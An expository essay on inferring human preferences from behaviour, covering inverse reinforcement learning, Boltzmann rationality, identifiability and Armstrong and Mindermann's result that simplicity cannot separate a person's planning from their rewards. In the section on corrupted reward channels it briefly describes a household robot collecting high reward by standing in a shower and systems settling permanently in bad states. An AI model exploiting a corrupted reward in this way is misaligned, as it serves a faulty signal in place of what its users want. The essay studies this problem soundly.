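# How complex a model of human planning must be to infer preferences from behaviour

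## Reading preferences from behaviour, and three senses of model complexity

Preference inference means working out what people want from a record of what they do. Economists have estimated preferences from choices since the 1970s, psychologists study how people guess one another's goals, and machine-learning researchers build systems that infer a person's aims so that nobody has to specify them by hand. In all three fields, actions are an imperfect guide to preferences because people forget things, put off work, act on false beliefs and follow habits. Inferring preferences therefore requires a model of how people get from what they want to what they do, and it is an open question how detailed that model has to be.

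Most formal work describes the person's surroundings as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states (the situations the person can be in), a set of actions, and the probabilities of the states that may follow each action in each state. The machine-learning researchers Steinhardt and Evans give the example of driving, where the states are the car's possible positions and orientations, the actions are the control signals, and the probabilities come from the car's dynamics. A reward function gives each action in each state a number for how much the person wants it. A policy specifies what the person does, or how likely they are to take each action, in every state. The planner is the mapping from a person's reward function to their policy, and it contains all their skill, false beliefs and biases. People who want the same things can behave differently because their planners differ,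 and it is also possible for people to behave exactly alike while wanting different things.

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward, starts from a reward function and looks for a good policy. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000) first stated the problem formally in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, for the case where the observed behaviour is optimal. Optimality is already a human model, meaning the planner that a learning system assumes when it reasons back from actions to rewards. Any difference between the assumed planner and the person's actual planner is misspecification. Some misspecification is close to unavoidable, because an exact model would need a complete account of how human preferences produce human behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out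 in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that such an account would settle many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology. Most IRL algorithms instead assume some form of noisy optimality.

Even with a correct model of the human, behaviour can fit more than one reward function. A reward function is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind determine it uniquely, up to harmless rescaling, and optimal behaviour alone is not enough to do this. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, a 2018 introduction to the field, gives the extreme case. If every reward is zero, every policy is optimal, so the all-zero reward function fits anything a person could do.

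### Why not simply copy the person

Imitation learning avoids all of these problems. The system learns which action the person takes in each state, without having to assume that the person acts well. There are two main reasons to infer preferences rather than only copy behaviour.

One advantage of knowing people's preferences is that we can predict their behaviour in new situations. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey comparing economists' methods with machine-learning ones, describes a study of the Danish car market. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, and the tax has varied so little that past behaviour doesn't directly show what a lower tax would do. Economists therefore estimated what Danish consumers want from cars and computed how people with those preferences would behave under other tax rates. They concluded that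 a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on petrol would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut emissions. Ng and Russell had the same advantage in mind when they called the reward function the most "succinct, robust, and transferable" definition of a task.

The other reason is to do better than the person. Someone who plays chess badly still wants to win, and a system that infers this can play well on their behalf, whereas a faithful copy plays badly too. Sometimes the preferences are themselves the goal. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the case where the aim is to know the rewards from the case where a system only has to learn an expert's task. The first case requires more accuracy, because the inferred rewards have to match what the person wants. When the aim is imitation, Skalse and Abate note, the rewards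 need not match the demonstrator's real intentions so long as they help the system imitate.

### One choice frequency, three different people

The most common way to allow for human error is Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that people choose better actions exponentially more often, with random errors only. The formula is

P(a | s) = exp(β·Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β·Q(s, b)),

where the sum runs over every action b available in state s. Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect after taking action a and acting optimally from then on, with later rewards counting for less by a fixed discount factor. The number β, the inverse temperature, sets how reliable the person is. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they settle on the best action almost every time.

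A commuter can take the motorway or the coast road home. If the choice has no later consequences, Q is simply the reward. With a reward of 1 for the motorway, 0 for the coast road, and β = 2, the commuter takes the motorway with probability exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(0)) ≈ 7.39 / 8.39, or about 88%.

IRL runs this calculation backwards. An observer who sees the motorway chosen 88% of the time takes the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.88 / 0.12), and gets about 2, which is β multiplied by the difference in reward. The observer cannot separate the two factors from this data, since a difference of 4 with β = 0.5 would fit equally well. For a single choice like this one, that hardly matters, because the motorway has the higher reward either way.

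The conclusion that the commuter prefers the motorway depends on the human model. Suppose instead that the commuter prefers the coast road by the same margin, but takes the motorway out of habit on 86.5% of evenings. On the remaining evenings they choose by the Boltzmann formula, which now gives the motorway a 12% chance. The total is 0.865 + 0.135 × 0.12, which is 88% again. A commuter with no preference between the roads would also fit, if habit governed somewhat fewer evenings.

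| What the commuter prefers | Evenings governed by habit | Motorway on the other evenings | Motorway overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| Neither | 76% | 50% | 88% |
| Coast road | 86.5% | 12% | 88% |

So even the sign of the inferred preference depends on the model of the human. A navigation app that modelled commuters as Boltzmann-rational would keep sending the third commuter down the motorway and count each trip as a success.

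More varied data would help somewhat. If the commuter moves to a new town with a similar pair of roads and no established habit, the first row of the table predicts the motorway 88% of the time and the last row 12%. But it is an assumption that the choices in the new town are the ones that reveal what the commuter wants. Someone could instead hold that the settled routine reveals this, and that the choices in the new town are mistakes made while the commuter is still adjusting. An assumption about what counts as a mistake or a preference is called a normative assumption, and behaviour alone cannot confirm it.

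The Boltzmann formula is open to the same dispute. Economists use an identical formula, the multinomial logit, and Rawat and Rust show how differently the two fields can interpret it. In the economists' version, the person always chooses the best option, and the choice looks random only because the observer cannot see everything that affects it. Perhaps the commuter has a parcel to collect by the sea on 12% of evenings. Ramachandran and Amir's version treats the 12% as error. Both versions give the same probabilities, but a system designed to correct the commuter's errors would help under Ramachandran and Amir's interpretation and get in the way under the economists'.

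Steinhardt and Evans worked through a hypothetical example in which two human models lead a computer to different conclusions as it observes more behaviour. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and leaves it to the last possible day. The computer observes her choice each day and estimates how much she values finishing. If its model assumes that Alice acts optimally apart from random noise, it becomes very confident after six days of delay that she does not care about the task, because a rational agent would do the work at once or never. A second model also allows for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give too much weight to immediate costs and benefits, which researchers have used to explain procrastination. With that model, the computer never becomes confident that she does not care. The improvement came from one mechanism, which Steinhardt and Evans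 added by hand because psychologists had already described it.

### Three senses of complexity

The habit model and the discounting model are both "more complex" than Boltzmann rationality, but the word covers at least three different quantities.

Description length, also known as Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Boltzmann rationality has a very short description, since a few lines of code can compute the values and turn them into probabilities. Adding a habit takes another line or two. A table of what a real person would do in every situation would be enormous unless some regularity in the person allowed it to be compressed. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018, as Skalse and Abate recount, that a search for the shortest joint account of a person's planner and rewards always admits degenerate solutions, so the shortest account can't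 be assumed to be the true one.

Another quantity is the number of free parameters, the numbers that a learning system adjusts to fit the data. It measures flexibility, which can differ from description length. A page of code can define a neural network with millions of adjustable weights, while a handbook of a thousand fixed rules about human error is long but may have nothing to adjust. Flexibility makes preferences harder to infer, because a flexible model can fit the same behaviour in many ways. Rawat and Rust count the unknowns for a person with a discount factor, a reward function and beliefs about what follows from each action. With |S| states and |A| actions, there are 1 + |S|(|A| − 1) + |S|²|A| unknowns, but only |S|(|A| − 1) numbers in the policy. A toy world of ten states and three actions therefore has 321 unknowns, and perfect knowledge of the person's behaviour supplies only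 20 numbers to determine them.

The remaining quantity is the information that someone must supply in advance because no behaviour reveals it. In the toy world, an economist would typically assume the discount factor and that the person's beliefs match the true probabilities. That still leaves too many unknown rewards. A standard remedy is to treat the reward of one "anchor" action as known in every state, which here means supplying ten more numbers that did not come from the data. Rawat and Rust call this assumption "far from innocuous", because wrong values for the anchor make the estimated rewards wrong too, while the model still fits the observed behaviour perfectly.

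In their starkest example, the reward for each action is the logarithm of how often the person takes it, so anyone can write the reward function down without thinking about the person. Under the softmax model, behaviour that is optimal for these rewards reproduces the observed policy exactly. But the rewards treat the value of an action's consequences as value of the action itself. If a student studies every night for an exam, the rewards describe a student who likes studying. The model's predictions hold until the university cancels the exam, when it predicts that the student will keep studying but the real student goes out instead.

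A human model that is simple in one sense can therefore be demanding in another. Boltzmann rationality is short and has one adjustable number, but its user must assume in advance that people do more often what they want more. The habit model is only slightly longer, but its user must specify which actions are habits and assume that habits do not count as preferences. The table of everything a person would do is vast and requires no assumptions about mistakes, but it does not specify what the person wants.

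People can also supply information without noticing. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a system that learns from video of two pilots, one of whom is attacked and hits back by reflex. To decide whether the blow reflects his values, a philosopher or neuroscientist might look into what went on in his head beforehand. A programmer who uses ready-made software to label actions has already decided this, probably without realising it. The learning system cannot correct that decision because it never observes the mental processes that lead from rewards to actions.

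### Why unlimited data do not settle it

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), argued in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015) that better data and computers would not reduce the central difficulty. To make the problem as easy as he could, he assumed unlimited computing power and access to the complete human policy, a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that person wants, and Christiano thought this problem was wide open. Asking the person does not solve it, because the table already contains their answer to every possible question, and an answer is also behaviour that may be mistaken.

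His argument concerns how to tell a good human model from a bad one. In ordinary machine learning, a more accurate model is better, but here a perfectly accurate model of the person leads to a perfect mimic, "and no farther". To outperform the person, a system needs a model of their errors, so that it can work out which parts of their behaviour to keep and which to discard. He therefore calls the error model "the main affair". The usual methods cannot learn one, because predictive accuracy doesn't separate good decisions from bad. For example, all three rows in the table of commuters predict the same evenings equally well, so no score for prediction can rank them.

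When models are imperfect, a false account of someone's preferences can predict their behaviour better than a true one. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who spends 99 days on a boring task in order to reach an important goal on day 100. A model that assumes the person enjoys boring tasks predicts their actions correctly 99% of the time. A model that represents the goal perfectly could get all 100 days right, but small errors in how it links the work to the goal could easily make it wrong on more than one day, and so less accurate than the false model. Steinhardt and Evans consider the reply that looking at behaviour in finer detail would reveal the true preference, since people who study for a purpose go about it differently from people who study for fun. They grant that this is reasonable, but point out that in language modelling at the time, models that treated a sentence as a simple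 chain of words had predicted text better than models built on its grammatical structure.

Christiano also doubted that anyone could write the error model down by hand. The error models in use were simple, such as random noise in the observations or a random choice weighted towards better actions, and he objected that people "are not rational agents with some noise on top". The most likely principled answer to what the human brain is optimising is something like reproductive success, which no one wants a helpful machine to promote. Cognitive scientists might one day find a better answer, but he thought they were more likely to conclude that the question was not well defined. In 2026, Rawat and Rust still find "relatively little work" on inferring the rewards of people whose rationality is limited.

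The point about accuracy seems right. Christiano also claims that a model of human imperfection is unlikely to be any easier to write than a complete model of human behaviour, but he does not derive this, and it may be too pessimistic. Alice's case suggests that an error model can be useful without being complete. How far a partial model can be trusted depends on how sensitive the inferred preferences are to errors in the human model. Skalse and Abate prove that the standard models tolerate some kinds of misspecification, but that even a mild mistake about the discount factor can lead to very large errors in the inferred rewards.

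A reader of Christiano's essay proposed that where a person's preference is undefined or highly uncertain, the system could fall back on preserving the person's freedom to act. This has some appeal, but it works only if the system can detect its own uncertainty. The model that treated Alice as optimal did not signal any uncertainty, and its confidence was highest when it was wrong.

Christiano made an exception for narrow domains, where people behave roughly rationally and a simple error model is roughly right. He thought the approach could work for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

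## Why simplicity does not separate preferences from planning

Christiano argued informally that even complete knowledge of a person's behaviour would not reveal what the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) formalised part of this argument in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Scientists usually prefer the simplest theory that fits the data, a rule called Occam's razor, and a learning system might use the same rule to choose among theories of a person. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that, whatever a person does, some absurd theories fit the behaviour and are about as short as the shortest theory that fits. The conclusion in their title also depends on a claim they argued for but did not prove, that any theory most people would accept is longer.

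### Planners and reward functions as a pair

The learner knows the person's surroundings and, as in Christiano's version, the person's entire policy, so it has nothing left to observe. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the policy gives exactly one action in each state. This loses little generality, because a state can include the whole history so far. Every reward lies between −1 and 1. A pair (p, R) of a planner and a reward function is compatible with the person's policy π if p(R) = π, meaning that someone who planned that way and had those wants would do exactly what this person does. The learner must pick the right pair out of all the compatible ones.

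Their Theorem 1 states that for every policy π and every reward function, some planner maps that reward function to π. To prove this, it is enough to consider the planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs π. Any behaviour is therefore compatible with any reward function.

A small count gives a feel for this. Suppose a commuter makes a single choice between the motorway and the coast road, and could prefer the motorway, prefer the coast road, or not care. A planner has to give an action for each of these three reward functions, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 planners and 24 pairs. The commuter takes the motorway. For each reward function, four of the eight planners lead to the motorway, so twelve pairs survive, four for each preference. An observer who began by treating all planners as equally likely has learned nothing about what the commuter wants. The observation becomes evidence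 about preferences only if the observer gives some planners more weight than others. In symbols, the probability of the behaviour given the rewards is

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) · P(p),

where the sum runs over all planners, and it has no value until someone supplies P(p).

IRL researchers already knew that several reward functions can fit the same behaviour, but the older ambiguities are milder than the one an unknown planner creates. Rescaling the rewards does not change the preferences they represent, and if the person is known to be optimal, watching them in enough different environments can resolve most of the remaining ambiguity. If the planner is unknown, more environments may not help, because each reward function can be paired with a planner that produces the observed behaviour in all of them.

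### The cost of acting without knowing the rewards

A system that cannot tell which reward function is right could still look for a cautious policy that does tolerably well under all of them, but there is a limit to how well this can work. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2017) studies systems whose reward signal may be wrong, such as a household robot that gets a high signal from standing in the shower. Regret is the value lost by following a policy instead of the best one for the true reward function. The paper proves that if the signal could be corrupted in any way, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half of the largest regret that any policy could incur.

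The proof pairs each world with a mirror image. Suppose that over ten steps the best policy earns 9 points and the worst earns 1. In the mirror world, every reward r becomes 1 − r, and the corruption changes so that the system receives the same signals as before. The system therefore behaves the same way in both worlds. If it earns G points in the first, it earns 10 − G in the mirror, and the best policy earns 9 in either. Its regrets are 9 − G and G − 1, which add up to 8, so at least one of them is 4 or more, which is at least half the largest possible regret of 8.

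*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), by Armstrong and Mindermann, carries this over by treating the planner as the corruption. The learner observes a distorted version of the best policy for the true rewards and knows nothing about the distortion. In the published reviews, one reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, saw little new in this step and advised putting less emphasis on it and more on simplicity. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) illustrates a later variant with two states. The true reward function rewards being in one of them, but the system does not know which. In the worst case, no policy does better than alternating between the two, which loses half of the attainable value whichever reward function is true.

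These are worst-case bounds for a learner that rules nothing out, including planners that always pursue the opposite of what the person wants. Everitt and colleagues say their theorem is not surprising, because if every corruption is possible, the observed reward has effectively no connection to the true one. Taken alone, the bounds have little practical importance, since nobody thinks that every planner is equally plausible.

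### Three short explanations of any person

Theorems of this kind are called no-free-lunch theorems, after results showing that no method of search or learning does well on every possible problem. The usual way around them is a simplicity prior. Before looking at the data, the learner gives each hypothesis a weight of about 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the length in bits of its shortest description. This works well for prediction. "The sun rises every day" and "the sun rises every day until next Tuesday" fit past observations equally well, but the prior gives the first more weight because it is shorter.

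Armstrong and Mindermann show that the same prior works poorly for planners and rewards by constructing three "degenerate" planner-reward pairs from the policy. The greedy planner in the table takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The negative of a planner reverses the sign of every reward before planning.

| Degenerate pair | What the person wants | How the person plans | What a system serving those wants would do |
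|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | Nothing | Follows the policy whatever the rewards are | Anything at all |
| Greedy planner, reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for everything else | To do exactly what they already do | Perfectly | Keep them doing it, mistakes included |
| Negated greedy planner, negated reward | To avoid everything they do | Perfectly backwards | Stop them doing it |

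All three pairs are compatible with the policy, so any of them would be enough to imitate the person, but not to help. The greedy pair resembles Rawat and Rust's student, whose rewards just restate what the student does.

The argument that these pairs are short rests on six basic operations:

- attach the zero reward function to a planner
- attach the greedy planner to a reward function
- run a planner on a reward function to get a policy
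- put a minus sign on both members of a pair
- turn a policy into the planner that always outputs it
- turn a policy into the reward function that pays for following it

Each of these operations needs only a few lines of code in an ordinary programming language, and combinations of them convert any compatible pair into a degenerate one. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language "c-reasonable" if these combinations never add more than c bits to the description of a pair.

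Proposition 7 then follows. In the shortest pair that fits the person, running the planner on the reward function produces the person's policy. Wrapping that policy in a planner that ignores its input, and adding the zero reward function, gives the indifferent pair, which is therefore at most c bits longer than the shortest pair. The same reasoning applies to the greedy pair and its negation, so all three are among the simplest explanations.

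Proposition 8 concerns the pair we want. If a sensible pair fits the policy, so does the pair with both signs reversed, because the two minus signs cancel. Adding or removing the signs lengthens the description by at most c bits, so the two descriptions have nearly the same length. Yet a system using the reversed pair would pursue the exact opposite of what the person wants.

Opposite preferences can explain the same action even in ordinary situations where nobody plans perfectly backwards. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player who calls with a very strong hand. Only one unlikely holding could beat it, but her opponent has been betting as if he has it. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to her opponent, want to flatter him by losing, and judge from his confidence that she will lose. The two reward functions are exact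 negatives of each other in this hand, and neither explanation makes her irrational. Watching her in other situations helps only an observer who already assumes something about how people plan, as with the commuter's move to a new town.

### What a simplicity prior does with the numbers

To illustrate what the propositions do and do not establish, suppose the shortest program for a person's policy takes one million bits. The indifferent pair takes 100 bits more than the policy, and a sensible pair takes 1,000 bits more than the indifferent pair. Reversing both signs in the sensible pair adds another ten bits.

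| Object (invented lengths) | Length in bits | Prior weight relative to the sensible pair |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 1,000,000 | not a pair |
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | 1,000,100 | 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹ |
| Sensible pair | 1,001,100 | 1 |
| Sensible pair with both signs reversed | 1,001,110 | 1/1,024 |

The sensible pair is only 0.1% longer than the indifferent one, but the prior makes the indifferent pair more probable by a factor with more than 300 digits. Observing more behaviour cannot change this, because every pair in the table predicts the behaviour equally well.

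However, the whole result depends on the 1,000-bit gap, which Proposition 7 does not establish. It only guarantees that the degenerate pairs are nearly as short as the shortest pair. Suppose the shortest program for the person's behaviour works by running a sensible planner on a sensible reward function. Then the sensible pair takes about a million bits, and the indifferent pair takes about 100 more, because it contains the same program inside a wrapper. The prior favours the sensible pair by 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, to one. Occam's razor therefore works in this case, even though both propositions still hold.

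Physics has degenerate theories of the same kind. One is that the universe began empty and the only law of nature is a list of everything that has ever happened. This theory is only slightly longer than the shortest theory, because it can use the shortest theory to generate the list. Few physicists worry about it, since they expect an ordinary theory to be shorter. For preferences, Armstrong and Mindermann need a reason to expect degenerate theories to be shorter than ordinary ones.

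In the published reviews, the reviewer quoted above objected to an earlier version of the proof because the constant c could be large and the number of pairs counted as "simplest" grows exponentially with it. The reviewer asked for an upper bound. The objection still applies to the later version, which leaves the choice of a low enough c to intuition. Two pairs 100 bits apart may count as comparable under the definition, even though a simplicity prior makes one about 10^30 times as probable as the other.

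### Is the sensible pair really longer?

Conjecture 9 in the paper is that sensible pairs are longer. "Sensible" means compatible with human judgements about rationality. Armstrong and Mindermann do not define it formally, because doing so would come close to solving the whole problem. The submitted version had instead assumed the claim in numerical form, which the same reviewer called a strong assumption without a justification. The reviewer found their reply convincing and raised the score. The support for the conjecture is still qualitative, and there are three kinds.

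One is the detail of human bias. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment on the anchoring effect by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2004), in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods. A sensible pair has to include the size of this effect and the reason it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, as well as the same details for every other bias in every situation.

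But most of that detail is already in the policy. A complete policy includes what a person would pay for each item after seeing each number, and the indifferent pair has to reproduce those prices too. The sensible pair needs extra information only for the judgement that the number should not matter and for the price the person would have named without it. A single rule about irrelevant numbers might cover thousands of cases, but "irrelevant" is hard to define. A number on a card raises what someone will pay for chocolate, and so does a better taste. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) argues that the anchoring bias is formally very close to a taste preference. The detail of bias is therefore good evidence that sensible pairs are long, but weaker evidence that they are longer than degenerate ones.

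Armstrong and Mindermann's second argument is meant to fill this gap. People disagree about what is rational, so specifying a particular sensible pair requires choices that the policy does not settle. American and Indian participants in a study by Miller (1984) explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Slovic and Tversky (1974) asked people about the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles in which many people violate the standard theory of rational choice. Participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. The order of survey questions can also affect how people describe their own values.

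This shows that a sensible pair contains information about whoever did the judging, though how much is harder to say. Choosing one of a thousand cultural variants takes only ten bits, and choosing one of a million takes twenty. The total becomes large only if there are many separate choices that do not follow from a few general principles. If several sensible pairs would be acceptable, disagreement among people increases the number of acceptable pairs, which makes it more likely that one of them is short. I think this is the best of the three arguments, but it supports a gap of unknown size.

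The remaining argument is that people have looked for a simple formula for thousands of years and have not found one. Economists came closest with revealed preference, the assumption that people choose what they want, but it fails whenever someone tries to reach a goal and doesn't. Armstrong and Mindermann call this record indicative and not a proof, which seems right, because nobody has ever had a complete human policy to work from and short programs can be very hard to find. The output of a random-number generator, for example, looks patternless to anyone who does not know the few lines of code behind it. In the published reviews, another NeurIPS reviewer complained that the paper made strong claims with few facts to support them.

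A stronger argument for the conjecture may be that the shortest program for a person's behaviour might be something like a simulation of a developing brain, with no part that corresponds neatly to a planner or a reward function. Any sensible pair of planner and reward function would then have to add a division that the program lacks. Whether brains contain such a division is partly a question for neuroscience.

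Even if Conjecture 9 is true, the size of the gap matters. In the invented example, the gap is a thousand bits, or about 125 characters of plain text, so a designer who knew exactly what to write could close it in a sentence or two. A gap of a million bits would take about 125,000 characters, which would be much harder to write by hand. The conjecture could be true in either case.

### Other languages and other measures of simplicity

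Description length depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that their result is false in some languages, since one could design a language in which the single symbol "0" stands for the sensible pair and every other pair takes a very long program. Description lengths in any two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. They respond by restricting the result to c-reasonable languages. This is fair, because the rigged language would have to lack any short way of running a planner on a reward function. Otherwise the policy would also have a short program, and so would the degenerate pairs. The language's designer would also have to know the sensible pair in advance.

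The extra length of the sign-reversed pair may also depend on the language the pairs are written in. In the invented example, the reversed pair is ten bits longer and so about a thousand times less likely. But engineers often write problems in terms of losses to minimise instead of rewards to maximise, and in a language built around losses, the sensible pair could be the one that needs the extra minus signs. The preferences inferred using the prior would then depend on a convention among programmers.

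One could also argue that a prior should count running time as well as length, because brains are finite and have to act quickly. An appendix by Armstrong and Mindermann considers two such measures, one that adds the running time to the length and one that adds its logarithm. Neither puts the indifferent pair at a disadvantage, because that pair takes about as long to run as the policy itself. The greedy pair is slower, since it checks the policy once for every available action. To avoid this, they give the planner access to the reward function's code, so that it can identify the policy inside and run it directly. The proof is only a sketch, and it extends Proposition 7 but does not address the conjecture, so a sensible pair could still be the simplest under these measures.

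Limiting the length of only the planner or only the reward function does not help, because one member of each degenerate pair is very short. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally long would exclude the three pairs in the table. But one could still meet that requirement by using the indifferent pair in some states and the greedy pair in the others, dividing the states so that the total lengths are about equal. Rohin Shah, in his introduction to Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, notes that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and does not clearly generalise to every technique that machine-learning researchers use to favour simple models. He regards it as suggestive for those techniques.

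### Speech, labels and normative assumptions

The policy covers speech as well as movement, as Christiano had pointed out, so a statement like "I wish I exercised more" is part of the behaviour to be explained, rather than separate evidence about which actions are mistakes. Armstrong adds that even all the psychology papers and fiction ever written would not solve the problem, since one of the simplest explanations is that people are always rational and say whatever serves their purposes, as a dishonest politician does. The learner can treat what people say as evidence about their preferences only if it assumes that they are, at least sometimes, describing themselves truthfully.

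Armstrong and Mindermann compare the problem of inferring preferences from behaviour to Hume's claim that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. "People are at least weakly rational", "anchoring is a bias" and Boltzmann rationality are all normative assumptions. They consider Boltzmann rationality too strong, because it leaves no room for systematic bias, and simplicity too weak. They hope that an assumption between the two, combined with enough data, will be sufficient.

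Physics also has theories that make identical predictions, but they do not raise the same difficulty. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a short post on the paper, describes a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity requires. Choosing the angel theory does no harm, because anyone can still use it to predict an orbit. The choice does matter for preferences, and a reader of the post gives the example of someone who drinks coffee and does not take heroin. One account says that drinking coffee is a mistake. Another says that the mistake is avoiding heroin, since the person would enjoy it and want more after trying it. Both accounts can predict the same behaviour, but a system that acted on the second would supply heroin.

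People disagree about how many normative assumptions are needed. A commenter on Armstrong's post argued that a few obvious ones would be enough. The commenter had picked up a knife that morning and made a sandwich instead of stabbing themselves, and thought that this alone ruled out the negated reward functions and many other dangerous ones. Armstrong replied that any particular reward function is easy to exclude, but that a great many wrong ones would remain, many of them simpler than the right one. Someone who kept adding examples until only the right one was left would in effect be writing it by hand. The commenter was not persuaded, and pointed out that one test can remove a large share of the possibilities at once.

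Both have a point, and a result from Everitt and colleagues suggests some caution about assumptions that merely sound strong. They assumed that at most two states have a corrupted reward, that the system can move freely between states, and that good states are plentiful, yet they still found cases in which a system that reasons correctly about the corruption settles permanently in a bad state. With ten states that might be corrupt, its average regret approaches 90% of the maximum reward.

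Armstrong later described an optimistic and a pessimistic possibility. In the optimistic one, a few labelled examples of biases and preferences are enough for the system to roughly distinguish the two, and it can then interpret everything people have written on the subject. In the pessimistic one, some biases resemble preferences more than they resemble other biases, so the system misclassifies them as soon as it moves beyond the examples, and making it more intelligent does not help. A commenter, Sammy Martin, suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of, because different biases affect each. For example, people discount the future more in their actions than in their statements. Martin accepted that some labelling would still be necessary, but thought it might be much less.

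### The principle of charity

W. V. Quine described a similar problem in the study of language in *Word and Object* (1960). He imagined a linguist trying to translate an unknown language using only the speakers' behaviour. If a speaker says "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past, the word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached part of a rabbit". Quine argued that incompatible translations could fit everything the speakers were disposed to say, much as incompatible pairs fit a complete policy.

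Donald Davidson argued in "Radical Interpretation" (1973) that the sentences a speaker accepts depend both on what the sentences mean and on what the speaker believes, so an interpreter cannot work out either without the other. His solution was the principle of charity, under which an interpreter interprets speakers so that most of what they believe is true by the interpreter's own standards.

David Lewis's paper of the same title (1974) is the closest to preference inference, because it includes desires. Lewis asked how to work out the beliefs, desires and meanings of a man named Karl from all the physical facts about him. These facts include the state of Karl's brain, so Lewis allowed himself more evidence than a policy contains, but he still relied on principles of interpretation. One principle is to represent Karl as having good reasons for what he does. Taken alone, it would permit the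 greedy pair, on which people have a perfect reason for everything they do because doing it is all they want. Lewis's version of charity rules this out by also requiring Karl's beliefs and desires to be roughly those he ought to have, given his life so far.

Davidson's principle of charity therefore serves as a normative assumption. Davidson thought we couldn't understand anyone without it, but the designer of a learning system has to choose which assumptions to build in. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from their result that people must already share some normative assumptions, because people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational.

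## Assumptions that make preferences identifiable

Economists who estimate preferences avoid the no-free-lunch result by choosing a planner in advance. They assume that people pursue their own aims competently, then ask what else they must assume for behaviour to determine the reward function.

### The bus engine model

In 1987 the economist John Rust published a study of Harold Zurcher, who managed maintenance for the city buses in Madison, Wisconsin. Every month Zurcher decided which buses needed a new engine. A new engine was expensive, but an old one cost more to run and might break down. Rust modelled this as a Markov decision process in which the state is the engine's mileage and the actions are to keep it or replace it. Mileage alone could not explain every decision, so Rust gave each action an extra reward that varied from month to month and only Zurcher could see. This reward could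 reflect, for example, whether a mechanic was free. Economists call such models dynamic discrete choice models.

If the extra rewards are independent over time and follow a particular bell-shaped curve, the extreme value distribution, the probability of each action is

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/σ),

where σ measures how much the extra rewards vary. This is the Boltzmann formula with 1/σ in place of β. Rawat and Rust describe how machine-learning researchers reached it by another route. In 2010 Ziebart and colleagues looked for the most random policy that still matches certain averages in a person's behaviour, and the answer was the same formula.

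Ramachandran and Amir's version, which treats the randomness as error, differs slightly because their Q is calculated as if the person will choose perfectly from the next step on. Suppose a commuter can drive home through either of two districts, one with two equally good roads and the other with a single road that is just as good. With σ = 1 and no discounting, Rust's commuter picks the first district two-thirds of the time, because on any given evening one of its two roads may have an extra benefit. Ramachandran and Amir's commuter picks it half the time.

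So the two interpretations of randomness, unobserved wants and errors, sometimes lead to different predictions. But this test can't establish that the commuter has unobserved wants, because Ziebart's model also predicts two-thirds without including them. Rawat and Rust cite a third interpretation, by Matejka and McKay (2015), in which the formula describes someone for whom gathering information about their options takes effort.

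### What stays hidden when the planner is known

Suppose the softmax model is exactly right, and an observer knows σ, the discount factor γ and the probability of every outcome. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions remain possible. The observer can pick any number v(s) for each state, to stand for how good it is to be there. Exactly one reward function then produces both those values and the observed policy π:

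r(s, a) = σ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′).

That leaves one free number, v(s), for each state. In the toy world of ten states, the anchor action determined these numbers. Setting every v(s) to zero gives the reward function under which the student who studies for an exam appears to enjoy studying.

An observer can use the free numbers to move reward from one moment to another. For example, a reward function could add 9 for walking into the office and subtract 10 for whatever the person does next. With a discount factor of 0.9, the two changes cancel when the person decides whether to go in, and the subtraction is the same for everything they could do once inside, so no behaviour in that environment would reveal the change.

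This matters only for some questions. If the employer adds a known bonus for coming in, both reward functions predict the same response, because the bonus adds the same amount to each. But they predict different responses if the employer changes the locks so that people who walk in are sometimes sent straight home. Rawat and Rust cite Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), who show that some predictions about new situations are reliable even when the rewards are not identifiable.

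Noise in people's choices helps identify their preferences. A perfect optimiser's choices show only which action is best, while the frequencies of noisy choices also show how much better it is, provided the observer knows the form of the noise. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, proved that an economist must supply the distribution of the unobserved rewards, the discount factor, and the present and future value of one reference action. Exactly one set of remaining rewards then fits the data, though other settings would yield different rewards that fit equally well.

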